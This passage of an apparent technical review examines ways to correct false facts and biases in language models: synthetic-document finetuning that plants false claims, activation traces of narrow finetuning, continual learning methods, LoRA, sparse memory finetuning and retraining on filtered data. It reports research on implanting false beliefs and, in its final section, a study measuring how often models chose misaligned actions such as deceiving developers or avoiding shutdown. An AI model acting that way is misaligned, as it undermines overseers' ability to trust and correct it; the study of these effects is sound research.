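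Detection doesn't prove that the model treats a claim as false, because the probe might respond to the style of the documents. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and the probe seemed to respond partly to how normal a statement was.

### Why the documents worked better

AlphaEdit requires each fact as a subject, an old answer and a new answer. This format suits a fact like the capital of France much better than a story with several linked parts. If an edit contains only "the amendment passed by 52% to 48%", nothing connects it to the other edits about the same vote. If it includes all the context, the key represents the context as well as the subject. Giving AlphaEdit more rewordings of each claim didn't reliably help.

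The documents also varied much more. When Slocum and colleagues replaced them with 40,000 paraphrases of the same description, the model answered direct questions about as well but did much worse on tasks that depended indirectly on the claim. O'Neill and colleagues saw a similar gap between repeating an invented fact and using it.

The comparison somewhat favors the document method, because Slocum and colleagues chose claims too complex for single edits and gave that method far more computing time. At about 500 tokens each, 40,000 documents come to 20 million tokens per claim, which they estimate cost about $80 to write. At that rate, correcting 1,000 facts would take 20 billion tokens and $80,000. The cost could be lower for plausible claims, many of which models adopted after training on only 2,000 to 10,000 documents.

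### Why blatant falsehoods stayed brittle

The most blatant falsehoods failed more often than less blatant ones on nearly every test. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could still identify it as false when asked to criticise a passage that relied on it. The old knowledge was therefore still in the weights, and the wording of the prompt helped determine which law the model used.

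Slocum and colleagues found that the probability the original model assigned to a claim partly predicted success, explaining around 60 per cent of the variation between claims on most of their measures. Using more varied documents helped most with blatant falsehoods. For one of these, repeating 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 different ones cut agreement with the claim in open-ended answers from 80 to 50 per cent.

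The most likely explanation is that a basic fact has too much other knowledge attached to it. An inverse cube law would change planetary orbits, tides and the length of the year, and the pretraining text describes all of these as they are under the correct law. Forty thousand documents can teach a new answer to questions about gravity, but they can't revise every calculation that depends on the old one. When prompted to check the claim, the model works out answers from the rest of its knowledge, and these contradict the new one. An obscure event has few such connections, so the documents can replace nearly everything the model learned about it.

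Another experiment fits this explanation. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The notice weakened the models' belief in blatant falsehoods but had almost no effect on their belief in more plausible claims. A correction document that describes the Great Wall myth at length and labels it as false may therefore still strengthen the myth. This risk is uncertain because real debunking articles also argue against the myth, while the documents in the experiment didn't argue against their false claims. Documents that presuppose the truth would avoid the risk.

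### Traces of the training topic

Slocum and colleagues found that training models on thousands of documents about one subject made them bring up the planted claim in conversations where it didn't belong. For example, a model trained on a false account of a drug's approval might mention the drug when a user asks about careers in health policy.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found the same bias toward the fine-tuning topic inside the network. They gave 10,000 unrelated web texts to models from before and after fine-tuning and compared their activations, the numbers each network computes as it reads. They averaged the difference across the texts for each of the first five tokens. When they translated these averages into words, many of the words came from the topic of the fine-tuning data. Adding the difference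 to the model's activations while it wrote made it produce text similar to the fine-tuning documents.

An AI agent received these results and could try five prompts on 33 fine-tuned models, 20 of which had learned false claims from synthetic documents. It identified the general topic of the fine-tuning data for 91 per cent of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39 per cent, even with 50 prompts.

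The trace seems to be a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by making cake-related text more likely whatever the input. When Minder and colleagues removed the trace from the activations, the models got worse at predicting the synthetic documents, and two of the three models tested also got better at predicting ordinary text.

Mixing in ordinary web text removed most of the trace. Adding 4,000 web documents to 40,000 synthetic ones reduced it greatly, and with equal numbers of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify the topic. But the extra text somewhat weakened the planted claims, most clearly in Llama 3.2 1B. A developer who corrects a fact this way should therefore test whether the model has learned the corrected fact and whether it mentions the subject too often.

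A developer can use the trace to identify the topic of the fine-tuning data, but not to determine whether the old answer remains in the model. Broader fine-tuning, such as training a base model to be a chat assistant, left little or no trace.

### From planting falsehoods to correcting them

Slocum and colleagues mostly replaced true answers with false ones, while a correction does the opposite. This should be easier in one way, because the rest of the model's knowledge supports the correction. The Great Wall myth, for example, conflicts with what a model has learned about eyesight and distance. Instructing the model to reason from first principles weakened its belief in the false law of gravity, but should strengthen its belief in a true claim. The results for blatant falsehoods therefore probably overstate how hard it is to correct an isolated myth.

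But the method depends on how plausible a claim is to the model, and a true claim can be implausible. If the training text consistently repeats an error along with many others that support it, the truth may conflict with most of what the model has learned about the subject. Krestnikov's models showed no preference for correct solutions when the wrong ones all followed the same false rule. A correction to such an error could be as brittle as the implanted belief in an inverse cube law.

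Tests of a correction should also put more emphasis on tasks like the smart oven, where nothing in the prompt invites scrutiny, because a surviving myth is more likely to return in them. Pressure tests are useful for a planted falsehood because scrutiny tends to bring back the truth.

Yang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence here because their questions involve real errors and right answers, but they tested editing, not synthetic documents. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on some true claims, but only as a comparison for the probe. A direct test would start with errors that a model learned in pretraining, train the model on documents that presuppose the truth, and repeat all the tests of generality and pressure.

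### Biases that don't fit on a list

Slocum and colleagues say their work is limited to isolated facts, and that larger systems of belief and beliefs about values remain untested. Many of the biases developers most want to correct are even less like facts than such beliefs.

ROME needs a subject and one new answer, but when a model continues "The nurse picked up" with "her" far too often, there is no single right continuation to substitute. An edit that made "his" more likely than "her" would replace one skew with another. The developer would also need separate edits for other occupations and contexts. Covering 500 occupations in 20 contexts each would take 10,000 edits, enough to seriously damage Llama 3 8B in Suresh and Hariharan's tests.

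A model trained on synthetic documents stating that many nurses are men might give the right figure when asked but still call the nurse "she" in every story about a hospital. Training on explicit statements about race similarly left the prejudice against a dialect in place. The framing effect is even harder to correct this way, because a document explaining it teaches the model a fact about psychology, which may not make the model's own answers any more consistent.

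A better way to correct the pronoun bias might be to mention male and female nurses at the desired rate in documents on many subjects. This would keep the most useful feature of Slocum and colleagues' method, the variety of its documents, without turning the bias into a list of claims. But the documents would then be ordinary contrary data and have the same limits.

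## Continual learning methods and whether they protect the bias too

A developer who can't write a bias as a list of facts has to correct it with ordinary training data, and training on new data damages old knowledge. Continual learning methods are designed to limit that damage. They penalise changes to important weights, replay old data, confine the new learning to a few weights, or train the model on its own outputs.

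None of these methods checks whether the old behaviour was right, so in theory a method that protects old knowledge well should also protect an old bias. Researchers have tested this directly, but mostly on small image classifiers.

### A penalty on changing important weights

Elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, adds a penalty to the loss on the new data:

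L(w) = L_new(w) + (λ/2) · Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ\*)²

Here wᵢ\* is the value of weight i after the old training, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. Fᵢ is the Fisher term, which measures how much the model's old answers depend on that weight:

Fᵢ = average of (∂ log P(y | x) / ∂wᵢ)²

The average runs over the old inputs x and the possible answers y, with each answer weighted by the probability the model gives it. A weight has a large Fisher term if changing it slightly would greatly change the model's answers on the old inputs. Near a minimum of the old loss, the Fisher term also approximates the curvature of that loss, which determines how much forgetting a change in the weight causes.

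Suppose the loss on the new data is ½ · a · (w − w_new)², so a is the strength of its pull towards w_new. The total loss is lowest at

w = (a · w_new + λF · w\*) / (a + λF)

If λF is nine times as large as a, the weight moves a tenth of the way from w\* to w_new. In the waterbird example, a background weight of 3 that the new data would reduce to zero ends at 2.7. Further training doesn't lower it because the combined loss is already at its minimum.

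In the one-weight model of 10,000 old and 200 new records, the penalty can keep a bias almost intact. At a prediction of 90 per cent, the Fisher term is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. If the developer sets λ to 50, the ratio of old to new records, the prediction ends at 88.3 per cent, almost the same as after refitting on all the records. The penalty makes the old records count again, which helps only if they were sound.

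A smaller λ allows a larger correction. With λ at 1, the prediction falls to about 35 per cent. But in a large network, lowering λ weakens the penalty on every weight, including those that hold useful knowledge.

Another weakness of the usual version of elastic weight consolidation is that it penalizes changes to each weight separately, ignoring how weights work together. In the earlier two-weight example, the weights 3 and −1 fit both the old and the new data perfectly, but with λ at 1 the method gives 2 and 1, which fit neither. A penalty that used the full table of curvature would give the perfect solution, but that table has an entry for every pair of weights, far too many to store for a large model.

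Other methods restrict changes more strictly. Chen and colleagues describe one called HAT, which learns masks that limit how much new training can change the units an earlier task uses. If a masked unit carries the bias, the new data may be unable to change it at all.

### Replaying old data or old answers

Chen and colleagues consider replay the most direct way to reduce forgetting, though it requires storing old training data, which can raise privacy problems.

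If the old data is biased, replaying it reinforces the bias, which is why the one-weight model settled at 82 per cent when only 10 per cent of the records contradicted the bias. A developer can avoid this by leaving biased examples out of the replay or by balancing them, but must first work out which examples support the bias. That is feasible for a labelled set of faces but much harder for trillions of tokens of web text.

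A model's own answers can replace the old data. In a method called learning without forgetting, the developer keeps a copy of the old model, runs it on the new inputs, and penalises the new model for giving different answers. Applied to the one-weight model, the prediction settles at

p = (0.1 + 0.9λ) / (1 + λ)

where λ is the weight given to the old model's answers. If λ is 9, the result is 82 per cent, the same as with replay. The old model's answers contain its bias even though nobody has stored a single biased record.

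### Shortcuts that carry over to later tasks

Lee, Jung and Moon (2024), in *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tested whether these methods carry a shortcut from one task to the next. In one experiment, they divided small photographs into tasks of ten classes each. They planted a shortcut by making most photographs grey in half the classes and leaving most in colour in the other half.

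One network was trained on a task with a 99-to-1 skew and then on a balanced task. A comparison network was trained on two balanced tasks. Bias on the second task was measured as the share of correctly classified test pictures that a network got wrong once they were changed from colour to grey or from grey to colour.

With plain fine-tuning, the biased first task raised the bias on the second task only slightly, to 11.5 per cent from 10.7 per cent when both tasks were balanced. The gap was larger with elastic weight consolidation, replay, learning without forgetting and PackNet, which freezes the weights an earlier task needs and trains only the rest. For most methods, the gap grew as Lee and colleagues adjusted the settings to preserve more old knowledge.

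When only the first of ten tasks was biased, the network could still be more biased on the tenth, especially at settings that favoured retaining old knowledge. With Learning without Forgetting, bias also grew with the number of biased tasks.

Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern when a model judged whether one sentence contradicted another. In the first dataset, contradictions often contained words such as "never" and "no", which the model could use as a shortcut. Training that preserved more of the first task also carried more of this shortcut into the second.

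When the second task was the biased one instead, settings that favoured new learning led the model to use the new shortcut on the first task as well. A correction dataset that contains an accidental shortcut could therefore introduce a bias into tasks where the model had none.

These experiments support the theory, but they don't fully test contrary data, because the second task rewarded neither the shortcut nor the opposite association. In the colour experiment, the second task also involved different classes.

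Nor do continual learning methods always make a model more biased than plain fine-tuning does. Lee and colleagues ran a sequence of ten colour tasks, each with a random amount of skew. They also tried a remedy that stores equal numbers of pictures for every combination of class and colour, then retrains the last layer on them. These are the averages over all ten tasks, with 1,000 stored pictures for replay and for the remedy:

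| Method | Accuracy | Bias | Accuracy after balanced retraining | Bias after balanced retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 20.5% | 52.9% | 31.0% | 46.5% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 41.1% | 46.2% | 47.5% | 37.2% |
| PackNet | 55.0% | 33.8% | 55.5% | 31.8% |
| Replay | 61.3% | 29.2% | 60.8% | 21.8% |
| Learning without forgetting | 67.8% | 28.3% | 70.5% | 20.6% |

Plain fine-tuning has the highest bias here, probably because the network had forgotten most of the earlier tasks. When a network barely recognises a picture, any change to the picture can easily alter its answer. In a sequence of face tasks where forgetting was slight, the accuracy gap between men and women was 27 points with plain fine-tuning and 26 to 29 points with the continual learning methods. Most of the differences between methods are no larger than the variation between runs.

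In an earlier version of the paper, *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation*, Lee, Jung and Moon (2023) reported that plain fine-tuning on balanced faces removed a gender bias learned in the first task. But Salman and colleagues found that some gender bias survived similar fine-tuning. Whether a bias persists when no continual learning method protects it therefore seems to depend on how the network learned it.

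Balanced retraining reduced the bias for every method in the table. On the faces, it cut the gap for elastic weight consolidation from 28 to 16 points, but accuracy fell from 95.0 to 88.5 per cent. With one variant of replay, the gap grew slightly. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier layers may still represent the shortcut, since balanced retraining usually changes only the last layer.

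### When the new data contradicts the old

In another experiment, Lee and colleagues trained a network on two tasks that both involved telling young faces from old ones. In the first task, 99 per cent of the young faces were women and 99 per cent of the old ones were men. The second task had the opposite skew. The researchers kept all the data from the first task for replay, so gender didn't predict age in the combined data.

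This worked well when the two sets of photographs were otherwise alike. Accuracy for men and women differed by only about 3 points in each task.

When everyone in the first set had their mouth closed and everyone in the second had it slightly open, the gaps were 63 and 44 points. The table shows how many young people the network identified correctly in the test photographs:

| Test photographs | Young women | Young men |
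|---|---|---|
| Mouth closed, as in the first task | 240 of 250 | 78 of 250 |
| Mouth open, as in the second task | 92 of 250 | 221 of 250 |

The network seems to have learned both biases and used the mouth in each photograph to choose between them. Even when the contrary data was as strong as the original data and the network forgot nothing, it was still badly biased on both kinds of photograph. Similarly, GPT-4o kept much of its bad behaviour for prompts that asked for Python code. Developers who collect contrary data should therefore make it resemble the old data in everything but the bias. Otherwise, the network may learn that the correction applies only to examples that look new.

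Busch, Kamath and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the Truth?*, tested new data both with and without a contradiction. They generated pictures of simple objects and trained an 18-layer network to recognise any picture that contained both a sphere and a small cube. Each of the three tasks had its own shortcut. In the first, all the positive pictures contained a blue object and none of the negative ones did. In the second, the shortcut was a metal object, and in the third it was a large one.

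In the compatible version, blue objects appeared only in the first task, so later tasks never contradicted the rule "blue means yes". In the contradictory version, blue objects could also appear in the later tasks' negative pictures. Busch and colleagues then tested the network on pictures in which none of the shortcuts worked. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Training method | Compatible tasks | Contradictory tasks |
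|---|---|---|
| One task after another | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 47.7% | 50.0% |
| Replay of 100 stored pictures | 50.1% | 51.0% |
| Replay of all earlier pictures | 49.9% | 72.6% |
| All tasks together from the start | 50.0% | 95.7% |

When the tasks were compatible, even the network trained on all of them together failed to learn about spheres and cubes, because the rule "blue, metal or large" solves all three tasks. Replay prevented forgetting, and the network still scored almost 100 per cent on the earlier tasks, but it relied on the shortcuts to do so.

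When the tasks contradicted each other, the network trained on all the data from the start learned the real rule almost perfectly. The network trained on the tasks in order kept every earlier image, so it ended with the same data, but it scored 23 points lower. Busch and colleagues explain that a network may keep only the information its shortcut needs, so when later data contradicts the shortcut, it no longer has the features it needs to learn the real rule.

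The order of training doesn't always matter this much. Busch and colleagues also tested a model that first identifies the objects in a picture and then reasons about their properties. It scored 69.9 per cent when it learned the contradictory tasks one after another, with all the earlier pictures kept for replay, and 70.8 per cent when it learned them together. Replay with only 100 pictures is also a harsh test of the method, because each task had 6,000 training pictures.

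*Towards Unbiased Continual Learning* (Capitani, Bonicelli and colleagues, 2025) also reports that biases in the training data can seriously impair continual learning by making models rely on shortcuts. The main lesson for developers from Busch and colleagues' experiment is that preventing forgetting and removing a shortcut are separate problems. Counting only how many old answers a model retains doesn't show whether it still relies on the shortcut.

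### LoRA and the frozen bias

Another way to limit forgetting is to train fewer numbers. LoRA builds its correction to a frozen table of weights W from two much smaller tables:

W′ = W + B · A

If W has 2,048 rows and columns, it contains about 4.2 million weights. If B has 64 columns and A has 64 rows, together they contain about 262,000 numbers, or 6 per cent as many.

The model adds B · A to W for every input, so freezing W doesn't isolate the old knowledge. A change learned from one example can affect the answer to any other, as Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*.

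The frozen weights also keep all of the old bias, and the added part has to cancel it out. In the one-weight model, the frozen weight stays at 2.20, and the correction has to reach −4.39 to bring the prediction down to 10 per cent. Removing the correction restores the original 90 per cent, and halving it gives 50 per cent. While the correction is in place, though, the model gives the same answers as if the developer had changed the weight itself, so freezing alone doesn't make a bias harder to correct.

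LoRA has had mixed results when new data contradicts what a model has already learned. It worked for most of the claims that Slocum and colleagues planted, but did poorly when Clemente and colleagues tested it on older models.

For new facts that don't contradict old ones, the best comparison comes from Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*. They taught a 1.3-billion-parameter language model 1,000 facts in sequence, using rewritten questions from TriviaQA, a quiz dataset. Each training batch contained many paraphrases of a single fact. They measured forgetting with NaturalQuestions, another set of factual questions. They scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the right answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

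At their best settings for learning, full fine-tuning reduced the NaturalQuestions score by 89 per cent and LoRA reduced it by 71 per cent. Lin and colleagues also trained both with plain gradient descent instead of the usual Adam-type method. These are some of the results:

| Training | Score on the new facts | Score on NaturalQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate too low to have an effect | 0.36 | 0.14 |
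| LoRA, learning rate 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| Full fine-tuning, learning rate 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning, learning rate 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.01 |

LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning when both learned about the same amount, but full fine-tuning could learn more. The scores started low, so an 89 per cent drop is a loss of only about 0.12 on the scale from 0 to 1. A model with higher starting scores could lose more points, and it might not lose the same proportion.

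### Updating a few memory slots

Lin and colleagues' own method, sparse memory fine-tuning, reduced the NaturalQuestions score by only 11 per cent while learning the new facts at least as well. The method needs a model with a memory layer, so they replaced the MLP block in one of the model's 22 layers with a table of a million slots. For each token, the memory layer computes a query, compares it with a key for every slot, and combines the contents of the 32 best matches. It does this four times in parallel, so each token uses only a tiny part of the table.

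Training every slot that a fact uses still causes a lot of forgetting, because many of those slots also help with grammar or general knowledge. Lin and colleagues therefore rank the slots with a formula from document search:

score = (slot's share of uses in this batch) × log((N + 1) / (n + 1))

N is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary web text, here 1,000, and n is the number of those batches that use the slot. A slot that accounts for 1 per cent of the uses in the new batch and appears in 9 of the web batches scores 0.01 × log(1001/10), or about 0.046. A slot that accounts for 5 per cent of the uses but appears in all 1,000 web batches scores zero. The method updates only the 500 highest-scoring slots and freezes the rest of the model.

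The ranking mattered most when very few slots could change. With only 50 slots, ranking them only by how often they were used in the new batch made the model learn less and forget more. For some facts, changing 25 slots was enough for the model to answer correctly.

Lin and colleagues also tried sparse memory fine-tuning on 1,824 passages from the source documents for 100 harder questions, allowing 10,000 slots to change in each step. It matched the other methods on these questions and caused much less forgetting.

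Both experiments were designed to add knowledge, not to contradict facts the model had already learned, and the method may be badly suited to correcting a widespread bias. If a model links nurses with "she" in thousands of ordinary sentences, it probably uses the slots behind this association constantly. Their scores would be close to zero, so training would leave them frozen and store the correction in rarely used slots. The model might then give the corrected answer only in contexts that activate those slots. This is a prediction from the formula, and it would be easy to test. The method is more promising for correcting an obscure false fact, which may depend on slots that little else uses.

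Needing a memory layer is also a practical obstacle, because most language models don't have one. Goyal and colleagues therefore replaced three MLP blocks in a finished model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct, with new memory layers. This made the model worse, so they trained the new layers on general conversations to repair the damage. Then they taught the model new facts from the same two sources that Lin and colleagues used.

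They also tried a different ranking for the slots, which compares how often the new batch uses a slot with how often ordinary text does. If these shares are p and q, the score is p · log(p/q). This version was more stable on the harder questions, but the original ranking kept more old knowledge on TriviaQA.

In both tests, the sparse method learned quickly and forgot little, while full fine-tuning damaged the model's arithmetic reasoning and learned little of the new material. Full fine-tuning learned new material well in Lin and colleagues' experiments, so Goyal and colleagues may have chosen poor settings for it, which would make the sparse method look better than it is. Their experiments also added knowledge, so they provide no evidence about correcting a bias either.

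### Learning from the model's own attempts

In ordinary fine-tuning, a model learns from answers that people or other models wrote. In on-policy training, it learns from answers it generates during training, and a reward or a teacher determines which become more likely. Online reinforcement learning works this way, and *RL's Razor* (Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal, 2025) argues that it causes less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning.

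A small example suggests why it might. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 90 per cent of the time and two acceptable answers 8 and 2 per cent of the time. One way to measure how far training changes the model is the KL divergence:

KL = Σ q · log(q/p)

Here p is the probability of an answer before training and q is its probability afterwards. The smallest change that eliminates the wrong answer keeps the two acceptable answers in their original proportion, at 80 and 20 per cent, and has a KL divergence of 2.30. Rewarding both acceptable answers equally tends to produce a similar result, because the model generates the more common one more often. If a fine-tuning dataset contains only the rarer answer, the model has to learn to give that answer 100 per cent of the time, which has a KL divergence of 3.91. The extra change doesn't help remove the error and may do more damage elsewhere.

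The same mechanism could make a strong bias harder to correct. Suppose only one answer is right, and the model gives it with probability p. In ordinary fine-tuning on the right answer, the slope for that answer's score is 1 − p in size. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for the right answer and zero otherwise, it averages

p · (1 − p)

The extra factor of p appears because the model is rewarded only when it produces the right answer. This factor reduces the slope from 0.9 to 0.09 when p is 10 per cent, and from 0.999 to about 0.001 when p is 0.1 per cent. Many training methods sample several answers to each question and compare their rewards, which can strengthen the signal but gives none if every answer is wrong. With eight samples, the chance of at least one right answer is 57 per cent when p is 10 per cent and only 0.8 per cent when p is 0.1 per cent.

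On-policy training should therefore work best for biases that the model already avoids some of the time. If a model calls the surgeon "she" in one story out of ten, it generates plenty of examples to reward. If it almost never does, it may need some ordinary fine-tuning first, which can cause forgetting. The reward also has to measure the bias across many stories, because no single story with a male surgeon is wrong. Evidence that on-policy training reduces forgetting while a model learns a new skill doesn't show that it can remove a bias the model has already learned.

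Self-distillation can help when a model rarely produces the right answer. The developer puts the correction in a prompt and uses the prompted model as a teacher for the same model without the prompt. The teacher may give the right answer often even if the student rarely does, so the training signal is stronger, and the teacher's style stays close to the student's. But the student can learn only what the prompt changes in the teacher. If a prompt about fairness improves the teacher's answers about race but doesn't change its judgements about dialect, training won't correct the student's judgements about dialect either.

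## Retraining on corrected data

Retraining starts from new random weights, whereas fine-tuning, model editing and continual learning start from weights that already contain the bias. Data the developer has left out therefore can't affect the retrained model directly, though it could do so indirectly, for example if the new dataset includes text the old model generated.

### The standard for removing data

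Researchers who study machine unlearning, the removal of particular data from a trained model, judge their methods against retraining. *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026) traces this standard to Cao and Yang, who proposed in 2015 that a model's outputs after unlearning should have the same distribution as those of a model trained from scratch without the deleted data. The comparison is between distributions because training runs with different random starting weights usually produce slightly different models.

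Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give a common definition of how close the two must be. For any set R of possible weights,

P(retrained model in R) ≤ e^ε · P(updated model in R) + δ

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, the match is perfect. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, no outcome can be more than about 10.5 per cent likelier for one model than for the other. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers overuse the word "unlearning", notes that a perfect match is rarely attainable for large models without retraining them.

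Retraining removes the influence of the deleted examples, but the model may learn the same thing from other examples. If a developer deletes two pictures of circles and many more remain, a retrained classifier will still recognise circles. Triantafillou and colleagues therefore distinguish "untraining" specific examples from "unlearning" a whole behaviour.

The one-weight model shows how much the missed examples matter. Suppose 8,000 of its 9,000 records with outcome A are errors. The other 2,000 records are correct, and half of them have outcome A, so the right prediction is 50 per cent.

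| Share of the errors deleted | Records left | Prediction after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 90.0% |
| 50% | 6,000 | 83.3% |
| 90% | 2,800 | 64.3% |
| 99% | 2,080 | 51.9% |
| All | 2,000 | 50.0% |

Deleting half the errors corrects only a sixth of the bias.

### Finding the bias and paying for the run

Searching a huge dataset is feasible when the unwanted text has a recognisable vocabulary. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about a hazardous area of biology before pretraining. Their first filter flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list, which were fewer than 9 per cent of the pretraining documents. In some versions, a small language model then checked the flagged documents. The filtering took less than 1 per cent as much computation as the training.

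Most social biases have no distinctive vocabulary that a developer could filter out of the training data. Deleting every sentence that links nurses with "she", for example, would remove much of what a model could learn about nursing. The developer would instead have to rewrite sentences, add new ones or sample the existing ones at different rates.

Retraining takes far more computing than filtering the data. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Pretraining* that training each of their 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens took about 20,000 H100 chip-hours, or more than ten days on 80 chips. Training compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so the K2-Horizon model with 5.1 billion parameters would need about 29 times as much, or nearly 600,000 H100 chip-hours, if it uses all its parameters for every token.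 The developer must then repeat the fine-tuning and every later stage on the new base model.

### Continued pretraining

An option that needs less compute is continued pretraining, which keeps the old weights and trains them on a large new dataset with the original objective. Pretraining usually ends at a low learning rate, which makes further learning slow. The developer therefore raises the rate again, which researchers call re-warming, and then gradually lowers it. *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2023) studied re-warming in a model with 410 million parameters.

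A year later, Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, combined re-warming with replay. After a short rise, their learning rate followed the curve

η = η_min + ½ (η_max − η_min)(1 + cos πs)

where s goes from 0 at the peak to 1 at the end of training. They used a peak of 0.0003 and a minimum of 0.00003, so the rate halfway down was 0.000165.

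In one experiment, researchers pretrained a model with 405 million parameters on 300 billion tokens of mostly English text, then trained it on 200 billion tokens of German. Replayed English text took the place of some of the German, so replay didn't make the runs longer.

| Training | Loss on English | Loss on German | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| German only, from random weights | 3.97 | 1.17 | 2.57 |
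| English, then German | 3.56 | 1.11 | 2.34 |
| English, then German with 5% replay | 2.57 | 1.12 | 1.85 |
| English, then German with 25% replay | 2.33 | 1.16 | 1.75 |
| Both together, from random weights | 2.26 | 1.25 | 1.75 |

With 25 per cent replay, the updated model had the same average loss as the fully retrained one. The update took 200 billion tokens, compared with 500 billion for full retraining. Ibrahim and colleagues also updated a 10-billion-parameter model from one English dataset to a newer one. With 5 per cent replay, its average loss was 0.02 higher than after full retraining, and the update used half as many tokens.

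These results don't show that continued pretraining can replace retraining for correcting a bias. The fully retrained models were also trained on all the old data, so matching them means keeping what they learned from it, including its biases. A developer correcting a bias needs to compare the result with a model that was never trained on the biased data.

The first two rows of the table come closer to that comparison. After 200 billion tokens of German with no replay, the model still predicted English better than a model trained only on German. Some of that advantage may come from the longer training, but a bias could persist in the same way. A higher peak learning rate made models learn more of the new data and forget more of the old, so it might weaken a bias further but also erase more useful knowledge.

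### Ten years of updates

Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, tested continued pretraining on 114 collections of web pages dating from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on the first collection and then updated it on each later one. In the most successful version, half the text in each update was replayed from earlier collections, and the peak learning rate fell from one update to the next. For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch, each on the data available up to a different date, with the dates about two years apart.

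The updated model used 440 billion tokens in total, while the seven retrained models used 1.16 trillion, or 2.6 times as many. On web pages that Li and colleagues had kept out of training, the updated model almost matched the retrained models for past months and did better for current and future months. One reason is that it received new data every month instead of every two years.

The 2.6-fold saving applies to a long series of updates. The last retrained model used only 220 billion tokens, half as many as the updated model, so a developer who needs a single corrected model can't expect that saving.

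The updated model also did worse on some tests, such as predicting the documentation for NumPy, an established programming library. On 22 standard tasks, the last retrained model averaged 50.6, compared with 50.1 for the best updated model. Li and colleagues suggest that the 2013 data may have had a lasting influence. When they trained the 2013 model on all the later collections at once, it scored 49.9. The differences are small, but a developer would want to avoid such an influence when the first dataset carries the bias.

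There is still no standard method for these updates. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend re-warming to roughly the original peak, but Li and colleagues got the best results on new data with a peak 30 times lower, probably because their updates were smaller and more frequent. *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training* (2026) offers formulas for the learning rate, which should be lower for updates that use more compute. *Replay on Demand* (2026) varies the amount of replay during training instead of fixing it in advance. Developers tend to introduce better data as they lower the learning rate, but *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) points out that this combination may not be optimal.

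An update can damage abilities that its designers didn't intend to change. In *Thomson* (2026), continued pretraining on sequences of about 8,000 tokens made models worse at handling long texts. Merging models and further training largely restored the ability.

### How long the effects of filtering last

O'Brien and colleagues pretrained models on filtered and unfiltered data to test whether filtering would keep out knowledge of a hazardous subject. The filtered models knew little about the subject, and their scores on unrelated tests didn't fall. They also resisted learning it through as many as 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. Methods meant to suppress knowledge after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of such fine-tuning. But the filtered models could still use the information when it was in the prompt.

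Other results are less encouraging. *DETER* (2026) tested filtering medical text out of the training data for models with up to about a billion parameters. After training on only 100,000 tokens of medical abstracts, the largest filtered model predicted such abstracts as well as an unfiltered model did. This doesn't directly contradict the more encouraging results, because the studies used different subjects and measures. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that leaving data out doesn't determine how easily a model can learn it later. A model retrained without a bias could therefore pick it up again from biased fine-tuning data.

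Filtering may also work better for facts than for tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that other researchers had pretrained on data with toxic text removed, and these models weren't consistently harder to push into bad behaviour by fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that precise knowledge comes from a small set of documents, while a tendency such as toxicity doesn't depend on such knowledge. If so, filtering should work better against an obscure false fact than against a common stereotype.

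### Adding text about good behaviour

Tice and colleagues tested whether pretraining text about AI affects how a model behaves when it acts as an AI assistant. They pretrained four models that differed only in this text. Each test question described a situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding shutdown. For some of the questions, they had generated thousands of documents about AI systems in similar situations. They based no documents on the other questions, so that they could test whether the effect would spread to them. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

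| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The added documents made up only about 1 per cent of the training data, but adding those about good behaviour helped more than removing text about AI. A developer who retrains a model to correct a bias may therefore need to add good examples as well as delete bad ones.

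All four models then received the same fine-tuning and preference training. When the prompt told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had seen the good examples chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model pretrained on ordinary text. After this training, the model that had seen extra documents about misaligned AI also behaved better than the one pretrained on ordinary text, so the harm from the bad examples didn't last.

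The good examples also worked when they were added after pretraining. Tice and colleagues trained the finished base model on another billion tokens, half of them from documents about good behaviour. After the later training stages, this model chose the misaligned action 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent for the model that had seen such documents throughout pretraining. For this tendency, an update with less than 0.2 per cent as many tokens as the original training worked nearly as well as retraining from scratch.

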